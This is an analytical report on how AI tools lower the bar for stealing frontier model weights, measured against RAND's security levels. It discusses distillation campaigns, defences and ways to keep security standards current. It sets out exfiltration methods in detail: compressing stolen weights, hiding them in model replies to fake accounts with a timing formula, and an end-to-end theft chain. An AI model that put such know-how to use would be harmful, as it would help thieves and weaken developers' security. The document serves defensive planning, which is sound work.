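| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | Late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
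| Flaws that have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | OC1 rises to 4 | Strong |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | OC1 and OC2 rise to 3 | Moderate |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | OC2 rises to 3, OC1 perhaps to 2 | Moderate for OC2, weak for OC1 |
| Zero-days in bulk | 1 | 1 | 2 | OC3 rises to 3, OC2 perhaps to 2 | Moderate for OC3, weak for OC2 |
| Gaining wider permissions | 2 | 3 | 5 | OC1 rises to 3, OC2 to 4 | Moderate |
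| Bugs in software that checks permissions | 1 | 1 | 2 | OC2 rises to 2 | Moderate |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | OC2 perhaps rises to 2 | Weak |
| Neglected alternative login systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | OC2 perhaps rises to 2 | Weak |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | OC2 rises to 3 | Moderate |
| Tampering with the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | OC2 perhaps rises to 3 | Weak |
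| Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | OC2 rises to 3 | Moderate |
| Outside code built into the company's own | 1 | 2 | 4 | OC2 perhaps rises to 3 | Weak |
| Suppliers that hold the company's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | OC3 perhaps rises to 3 | Weak |

The evidence that AI helps weaker attackers is clearest for flaws that already have a patch, because it comes from both tests and real break-ins. An AI agent solved all of RAND's hacking challenges with almost no human help, and the attacker in the OALABS logs got into at least 14 companies by making vague requests to an AI. The evidence is similar for reported flaws without a full patch, but attackers have less to copy from and there are fewer public cases.

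The lone hacktivist's WordPress exploit and the low cost of using AI to search for zero-days both support a higher zero-day score for professionals. An amateur could also pay for a few searches, but might find nothing usable.

Agents gain wider permissions on AISI's simulated networks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes took over a small network at a price an amateur could afford. Those networks have no active defenders, but that matters less here than it would for a frontier developer, because RAND's average company has only common security. A score of 3 for amateurs is therefore fairly cautious.

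The best evidence on permission checks is Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which used a flaw in single sign-on. The break-in took roughly the resources of a lone professional, though the researchers were specialists and had permission to try. The evidence on encryption flaws and forgotten login systems is mostly that models find them in tests.

Machine-learning software, the tools for training and running models, probably gets less scrutiny than browsers. The MONAI Label case shows that agents can find zero-days in this software. But the suspected attackers were linked to China, so the case doesn't show that a lone professional could use such a flaw to reach an AI company's servers.

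Supply-chain attacks can go through a supplier's product or through outside code that the company builds into its own software. Cathedral got into Anthropic through a supplier's product, with a small team and a few days' work, so the professional's score of 2 looks too low. Tampering with outside code is slower because the attacker has to take over a maintainer's account or win the maintainer's trust, then wait for the target to install the new version. AI can pick out a weak package and write the malicious change, but it can't make the target update. Attackers sometimes have a shortcut, though. British government teams found a flaw in their own automation that let an outsider run code by posting a comment.

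Five of these judgements raise a class's score above 1, the point at which RAND starts to require defences. All except the one on permission checks are qualified with "perhaps".

### Routes that have barely changed

| Vector | OC1 to OC5 | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to the systems | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 | A person in the building |
| Planting a portable device | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | A person to plug it in |
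| Getting at devices in other places | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | A person near the device |
| Getting past locks, cameras and alarms | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | People on site, and sometimes hacking |
| Breaking tamper-resistant hardware | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | The hardware and a laboratory |
| Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | Armed people |
| Military takeover | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | An army |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | A carrier, such as an infected drive |
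| Side channels, including leaked emanations | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Closeness to the machine, or a place on the same one |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | Access to rooms or telephone and internet lines |
| Bribes; extortion | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Money or a credible threat |
| Candidate placement; organisational leverage | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | A trusted employee, or power over the company |
| Access that the organisation approves | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | A legitimate reason for access |
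| Deliberate backdoor in a product or protocol | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | Influence over whoever makes it |
| Secret material that undermines a protocol | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | The secret itself |
| Model extraction | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | A method that works on a whole frontier model |

Some of these attacks were cheap before AI. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device, which helps explain why even amateurs score 2 for planting one. AI can write the program that runs through the cable, but someone still has to plug the cable in.

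A network with no outside connection also keeps an agent from using its main strength, which is trying something, reading the result and trying again. Code that arrives on an infected drive has to work without further instructions, and it then needs some way to send the weights back.

AI doesn't give an attacker the money to offer a convincing bribe or buy a stake in the company. AI has made it easier to try to get operatives hired at many companies at once, but that helps little against one particular employer.

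The judgment "barely changed" rests more on reasoning than on experiments, since the public tests mostly give agents software to attack. It is least certain for electronic locks and cameras, side channels, and model extraction, because attackers can pursue all three partly through code. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier extraction work that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface. A frontier model has many layers, so that is still far from stealing the whole model.

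### Moving terabytes out

An attacker who reaches the weights still has to get a very large file out. If a company lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the network that holds the weights, one terabyte takes 1,000 days to get out, or about 63 days if the attacker compresses it 16-fold. Among RAND's attacker classes, only OC5 has 1,000 days. A gang in OC3 has several months, which is enough time to take out the compressed file, but a lone professional with several weeks would run out of time.

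The 16-fold figure comes from Brown and colleagues. Companies need their compressed models to run quickly, which limits how small they can make them. A thief can compress further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it with more training. Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a shared list, so the thief has to send only the list and the position of each match. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way.

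They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Version | Bits per weight | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 56.5% |
| Their method, after repair | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| Existing compression method | 1.15 | 23.5% |
| Random weights, same repair training | – | 25.6% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the existing method destroyed the model at this size. The random weights also stayed at chance, which shows that the repair training didn't simply reteach the model everything. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about a 14-fold reduction, not 16-fold, but the difference hardly matters here.

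The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. If cost scales with the amount of data, repairing a model that cost $200 million to train would cost roughly $30,000, which a gang could afford but a lone professional couldn't.

The results were worse on a model with 7 billion weights, whose score fell from 70.5 percent to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight and to 65.5 percent at 3 bits. It got only a twentieth as much repair training, so more might have helped. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model could shrink 160-fold, but for that model they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not how well the model worked. Sixteenfold compression of a frontier model is therefore plausible but unproven.

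Compression also saves the attacker less time if the company already runs a compressed model, as companies often do. If the terabyte is a copy at 4 bits per weight, shrinking it to 1 bit makes it only four times smaller, and the theft takes 250 days.

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the server running the model and can read the unencrypted weights. Their estimates therefore cover only the last step of a theft. The attacker has no way to plug in a drive, and the company inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in the model's replies to fake customer accounts. The time this takes is:

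days = (size of the weights × compression ratio) ÷ (daily output per account × number of accounts × share of output that can hide data)

They use a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, and a compression ratio of 1/32. Their upper estimates for the attacker are 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the output. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

| What an average customer receives | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
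|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters even more than the compression. A company can reduce the danger by generating images and video on separate servers, so that the server holding the language model's weights sends out only text.

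The odds of a successful theft depend heavily on the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance per day, which gives the 188-day theft an 83 percent chance of success. At 1 percent per day, the chance of success falls to 15 percent. They acknowledge that their model ignores how heavier activity might raise the risk of detection, and that compressing the weights on the victim's own servers could expose the attacker.

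A weak attacker would struggle to get the 200,000 accounts. Lawfare reports that Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the copying campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. With 24,000 accounts receiving text at the average rate, the compressed theft would take more than four years. Even 188 days is a long time if free open-weight models are only four to seven months behind.

### Defences against slow theft

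Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 for using the size of the weights as a defence. Anthropic has since adopted this defence, and its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary" limits on outgoing data, which also help security staff spot a theft from unusual traffic. Anthropic aimed these protections at non-state attackers and combined them with a rule that two people must authorise some actions.

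A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, so a limit at that level could let out a terabyte of weights in a day. Compressing the replies allows a lower limit. The limit also has to cover the whole site, because an attacker who controls 10,000 servers could send out a terabyte with only 100 megabytes from each. Research systems that don't serve customers can have much tighter limits.

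Brown and colleagues tested three ways to protect the weights themselves. One was to train a model to resist compression, which made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another was to change the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this for a single layer with standard mathematics, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

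They preferred the third defence, a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was running. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training. They didn't test it against someone trying to remove it, and it only helps trace a model after the theft.

Companies can also look for weights hidden in replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a random sample of replies against what the model should have produced. This detects hidden messages but doesn't block them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the method so companies can check after every reply while keeping false alarms rare. Some attackers who knew how the model picks its words went undetected for 250 replies, but they could hide only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

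That rate, 0.03 bits per token, is enough to leak a password but probably not a model. Leaking a terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold would take about 17 trillion tokens, which Brown and colleagues' 200,000 text accounts would need about 34 years to receive.

### Distillation

Distillation avoids all these obstacles because the attacker never needs access to the weights. RAND scored it 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for the five classes. *DistillGuard* (2026) says that an attacker can copy a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars, and that the provider can't tell these queries from legitimate ones. A student model trained this cheaply may imitate its teacher on a narrow task, but Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically do much worse than the originals.

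The large distillation campaigns come from companies that already train their own models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models by extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It says the Chinese government probably knew. The firms allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get round regional bans. If a provider blocked one route, the firms' systems automatically switched to another.

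The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. In an earlier statement, which CSET translated, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

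The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. Anthropic's figures also differ widely between the firms. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax and more than 3.4 million for Moonshot, and judges DeepSeek's use too small to matter much for its next model. Those figures cover only the activity that Anthropic detected on its own service.

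Independent writers doubt that copying explains most of China's progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that frontier models' answers give training a very good start, but argues that Chinese labs would not suffer massively without them. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, by natolambert, adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. There is therefore better evidence that the campaigns took place than that they produced near-frontier models by themselves.

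Providers have no reliable way to stop distillation. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Providers already show a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the full text, but *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that student models still learned something from the summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that defences weakened once the student model trained further by trial and error, although the paper tested only small models on mathematics.

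RAND's score of 1 for amateurs and lone professionals still looks right, because using a model's answers to train a near-frontier model takes a strong base model, many chips and skilled staff. Weak attackers may still benefit from models that others train this way. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based. If so, any criminal can now download a model with some of a closed model's capabilities.

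### One theft from start to finish

Suppose a criminal gang wants to steal model weights from a developer that keeps them on a separate network, requires two people to approve direct access, and limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day. The gang has an open-weight agent but no insider. The classes in the table are judgements about who could complete each step, assuming they had completed the earlier ones.

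| Link | Weakest class likely to manage it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Break into business software from a supplier | OC2 | Cathedral's route into Anthropic |
| Collect logins and spread | OC2 | Simulated networks and the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Work out who can reach the weights | OC2 | Staff records and internal messages |
| Take over a machine that can read the weights | OC3, with low confidence | No public case |
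| Send out a terabyte unnoticed | OC4 | The time it takes and models' weak stealth |

The gang could buy or automate most of the work in the first three links. The fourth is harder because one stolen login isn't enough. The gang needs a second person's approval or a flaw in the software that enforces this requirement, and AI has improved the gang's chances of finding such a flaw.

The last step still requires a strong attacker. Even with 16-fold compression, the gang has to stay on a closely watched server for about 63 days. If the defenders have a 1 percent chance of catching it each day, it succeeds about 53 percent of the time; at 5 percent a day, it succeeds about 4 percent of the time. It also has to stay in contact with its software inside the network throughout. In Murray and colleagues' model of a ransomware attack, losing that contact makes the attack fail. A state operation has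 specialists in staying hidden and servers that are hard to trace, whereas GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evasion than the model before it.

This link depends on how tightly the company limits outgoing data. A gang that had reached the weights could transfer the uncompressed terabyte in less than a day over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second. An insider who could carry the weights out on a drive wouldn't need the connection.

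## Keeping attack inventories and security levels current

AI has probably made about a third of RAND's 38 theft routes easier for weaker attackers, but anyone who plans with RAND's table is still using scores from 2024. RAND called the scores estimates of "current feasibility", warned that new ideas and tools would make existing attacks more accessible, and thought the security levels would need correcting over time. It didn't set a date for a revision or name an event that would start one.

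### What RAND's 2026 report updated

The report on research insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 lists 44 attack vectors, up from 38, but most of the six new ones would do little to help someone copy terabytes of weights. They mostly cover secrets that someone can remember or overhear. The six are former employees, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information.

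Only 30 of the report's 44 vectors correspond directly to a 2024 vector, although it describes 38 as inherited from 2024. Eight of the 2024 vectors have no entry of their own in the new list, and AI may have helped weaker attackers with four of those: zero-days in bulk, bugs in software that checks permissions, neglected alternative login systems, and tampering with the machine-learning supply chain. The security levels for insights supplement those for weights, so a company protecting weights still has to use the 2024 list and its scores.

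The expert ratings behind the 2026 report are also about 14 months older than the report itself. Experts filled in worksheets two weeks before a workshop in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out between the workshop and publication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later interviewed experts and collected comments on a draft, so some of the material is newer. Of the 20 workshop participants, four specialised in security engineering and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research.

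The 2026 report reprints the 2024 definitions of attacker classes unchanged, and these don't mention AI tools. Where the 2026 report discusses AI as a threat, it mostly means the victim's own AI, such as a coding assistant that reveals secret code to staff who shouldn't see it. The researchers had a label for attacks by AI agents when they sorted their workshop notes, but they didn't add an attack vector for these or a class of attacker that uses AI agents.

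### Two ways to count an attacker's AI

RAND's definitions can account for AI in two ways. RAND defines an OC3 operation as one "comparable to" the work of a ten-person gang. If the comparison is about the attacker's resources, a lone professional with an AI agent is still OC2, and AI raises OC2's scores on some vectors. If it is about what the attacker can achieve, a lone professional whose agent does a gang's work becomes OC3, so the scores stay the same but there are many more OC3 attackers.

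The choice affects what a company has to build. Under the first reading, a company at SL2 needs extra defences only on the routes that AI has opened to lone professionals. Under the second, it needs all of SL3 to stop the same people, including defences against insiders. The first reading fits the evidence better, because an agent doesn't give a lone professional an insider's access, so requiring all of SL3 is too much. Using both readings would count AI's effect twice, by raising the professional's score for zero-days and also treating the professional as a gang.

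### How a company can lose a level without changing anything

A developer that has put in place everything RAND lists for SL3 may still lack specific defences against candidate placement. RAND lists those defences only from SL4 because it scores the attack 1 for criminal gangs.

Now suppose that better interview coaching and forged documents raise a gang's chance of success from 18 to 22 percent (invented figures), past the 20 percent limit for a score of 1. The change has three effects:

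1. The gang's score rises from 1 to 2.
2. Under RAND's rule for assigning defences, those against placement move from SL4 to SL3.
3. The developer doesn't have those defences, so it no longer meets SL3.

The closest measures on RAND's SL4 list are a more advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. The developer would have to add something like them, even though its network, staff and rules have not changed.

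Part of the problem is that "SL3" refers both to a goal, stopping gangs and insiders, and to the list of measures that experts thought in 2024 would achieve it. The developer still has everything on the list but no longer meets the goal. Companies and regulators should put a date on any level they mention, because a claim to meet "the 2024 list for SL3" would still be true.

The example also shows that a small change can matter a lot. Experts can't estimate these chances to within four points, so it would help if RAND published the range of expert opinion for any vector close to the threshold.

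A shift like this has probably already happened one level down. A lone professional now seems able to exploit bugs in permission-checking software, so defences that RAND starts at SL3 belong in SL2. SL5 avoids this problem because it already has to cover all 38 attack vectors, but a company at SL5 still has to worry about how AI helps state attackers.

Scores could also fall if AI helps average companies fix flaws faster, so anyone updating the scores would have to reassess the targets as well as the attackers.

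### Five remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to score the vectors again. RAND's full table has 190 scores (38 vectors, each scored for five classes). Open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. If a new survey took 14 months, as long as the time between the 2025 workshop and the 2026 report, these models could close that gap two or three times before the results came out.

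A much smaller survey would catch most of the changes that matter. Ten vectors already score above 1 for amateurs, so their defences can't move to a lower level. For each of the other 28, experts would only need to check whether the strongest class that scored 1 in 2024 still does, so they would review 28 scores instead of 190. If a score has risen, they can check the next class down. A small panel could do this twice a year, though it would miss attacks that aren't on the list.

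RAND could also redefine the classes to include AI. An amateur might become one person with several days, $1,000 and the best model that anyone can download. This would take little work and make experts consider AI every time they give a score. But the definition would change whenever a better model came out, even if nobody edited the text, so each set of scores would need to name the model the experts had in mind. The new scores also wouldn't be directly comparable with those from 2024.

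A third remedy is to start a review when a test shows that AI has gained an important ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, recommends updating threat models in response to new capability tests, threat intelligence, security research and incidents. It is hard to choose a test result that everyone will recognise. Meta, for example, has a threshold for a model that can automatically take over a company network protected by best practices, but the forum points out that there is limited agreement on what those practices are. AISI and Irregular already seem to disagree about what "hardened" means, so the trigger for a review should specify a particular test network and a success rate.

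OpenAI's response to its Astra model shows how quickly a company can act on a test result, and how burdensome this can be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking. It required monitoring whenever the model used tools, and applied its strictest security rules to work involving Astra. OpenAI did this before it was certain of the rating, which its *Path to Astra* confirmed only on 1 September.

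OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to the test result. The new rules were mainly meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but some of them, such as stronger isolation between networks, should also make theft by outsiders harder.

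A company can also aim one level higher than it currently needs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version of this. Anthropic began building its ASL-3 protections, which include security for model weights, when its best model didn't yet require them. It also applies the stricter standard to a model unless it has established that the model is far enough below the threshold. Both decisions leave room for error about a model's abilities, and a company could leave similar room for error about attackers.

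Moving up a full security level is expensive. Going from SL3 to SL4 requires twice as many layers of security and special hardware for every outside connection to the weights, and RAND expects bigger losses of productivity and convenience. A company at SL3 could spend much less than it would on all of SL4 by starting with the defences it is most likely to need, such as those against the three state-level routes that depend partly on code: model extraction, side channels, and getting past electronic locks and cameras.

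The last remedy is for a company to use AI to attack its own defences. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Cathedral, whose agents had got into Anthropic's business systems, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. A test like this measures one company's actual defences, whereas RAND's scores are for an average company. RAND put automated attempts to steal the weights on its SL4 list in 2024, but AISI's search of its own platform suggests they may now be cheap enough for companies at lower security levels.

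These tests are also limited because testers usually can't bribe or threaten staff, and defences that hold against today's model may fail against the next one.

The table lists who could do each of these tasks and how often. The intervals are judgements based on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

| Remedy | Who could do it | How often | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the vectors again | RAND or a similar body, with a standing panel | The 28 key scores twice a year, the full table every two years | Experts' time |
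| Include AI in the class definitions | RAND, with developers and governments | Once, then name the model in each new set of scores | Harder comparisons with 2024 |
| Review after a capability result | Developers, using tests by bodies such as AISI and CAISI | After each large jump, and when an open model matches it | Paused research and extra monitoring |
| Aim one level higher | Developers | Decide early for slow projects, then check every year | Hardware, buildings and slower research |
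| Attack the defences with AI | Developers and outside testers | Continuously, with a larger exercise for each new model | Computing, and staff to fix flaws |

### Why a trigger comes too late for slow projects

When a closed model first shows a new hacking ability, companies have roughly four to seven months' warning before anyone can download an open model that matches it. The warning is shorter if attackers find a way around the closed model's safeguards.

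That is enough time to shorten patching deadlines, remove old permissions or change how the help desk resets passwords, but not for bigger projects. RAND thought a company could complete most of its urgent recommendations in about a year, including cutting the number of people with access to the weights and making the weights harder to copy from the software that handles them. A company that starts a one-year project when the warning comes will finish five to eight months late. RAND estimated that some defences needed against the strongest states could take five years, so a company that waits for a warning to start those would finish more than four years late.

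A company can therefore wait for capability results before making quick changes, but it has to start slow projects early, based on a forecast of what attackers will be able to do when the work is finished.

### Which attackers developers plan for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier AI risks in 2025. The frameworks differ in how clearly they specify which thieves a company expects to stop.

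Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the clearest list of attackers. Its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks using zero-days. AI makes the standard harder to meet, because a gang that learns to build such attacks with an AI agent still lacks a state's resources and so isn't excluded. Anthropic would have to stop it, even though very few such groups could build these attacks when the policy was written.

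A company can also make a standard easier to meet. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the standard's exceptions to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 don't require the same protection even though they share a number.

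Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The company now also publishes risk reports on its models and a roadmap of detailed safety goals. It calls the policy a living document and had updated it three more times by the end of May. According to its change log, those updates mostly concerned AI research, outside review, and chemical and biological weapons. So a company can revise its policy often without reconsidering who might steal its weights.

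OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, approval by more than one person, and limits on how fast staff can access them. It mentions insider threats but doesn't specify whether the protections should stop a lone professional, a gang or a state, so outsiders can't match the protections to one of RAND's security levels.

OpenAI reviews the framework at least every 12 months and may change it in response to developments such as new model capabilities or incidents at other companies. It also considers every six months whether to update the risk reports for its most capable models under EU rules. These reviews can lead to updates, but OpenAI can't use them to check whether its list of attackers is out of date if it has no such list.

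OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links security requirements to a model's hacking ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a High rating for hacking triggers security controls, but that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to a Critical rating. The framework did require safeguards during development for Critical models. OpenAI worked out many of the details in August 2026, when it already had a model that might be Critical, and it plans to revise the framework.

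Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's security levels directly. For example, it recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks. This makes its aims easy to compare with RAND's, but any change in what SL2 requires also affects Google's recommendation.

### What the rules require

Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must state which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outside groups, and it should take account of what the developer's models can do. California's SB 53 is less specific and requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

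OpenAI reviews its framework every year under both the Californian law and the EU code, and it publishes material changes within 30 days. That interval is reasonable for reviewing a whole framework, but open-weight models could catch up with the frontier two or three times in a year. Regulators could keep the yearly review and add a short check of the attacker list whenever an open-weight model passes an agreed test.

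The SL5 standard drafted in 2026 is for companies that want to stop the strongest states, so the attackers it has to stop stay the same even if gangs become able to use more attack routes. It could still go out of date if AI helps states get round a defence it relies on, such as keeping the weights in isolated buildings.

### Whether levels that keep changing are any use

A security manager could reasonably object that nobody can plan around a standard that keeps changing. If RAND issued a new list every time open models caught up with the frontier, a developer would get eight to 15 lists during a five-year project. Suppliers and auditors would struggle to keep up, and companies might put off expensive work because the next list could make it unnecessary.

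Reviewing more often can also make each review worse. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff wanted more time to get the models to show their full abilities. It then changed the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which can lock in measures that don't work if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

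The objection is convincing against changing everything at once, but different parts of the levels can change at different speeds. The goals can stay fixed, so that SL3 always means stopping gangs and insiders. The list of measures can be dated, and each new list can include a deadline for companies to adopt it. Quick measures such as patching deadlines can change several times a year without disrupting a building project.

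The slow measures are also the least likely to become useless when a score changes. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows a thief who got in through a zero-day as much as one who got in through a planted employee, so a company that builds one doesn't need to predict which route AI will open next.

If lists are dated, a company could keep advertising that it meets the 2024 list for SL3 long after gangs have found ways round it. An expiry date on such claims would help, perhaps 12 months after a new list comes out. The company would still be exposed during those 12 months, so it should fix the most dangerous gaps first rather than wait for the deadline.

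RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next. But it says a company that has to move up several levels within a few years should start on the slowest higher-level measures while it finishes the lower ones. As AI keeps making more attack routes available to weaker attackers, more companies will have to move up that quickly.
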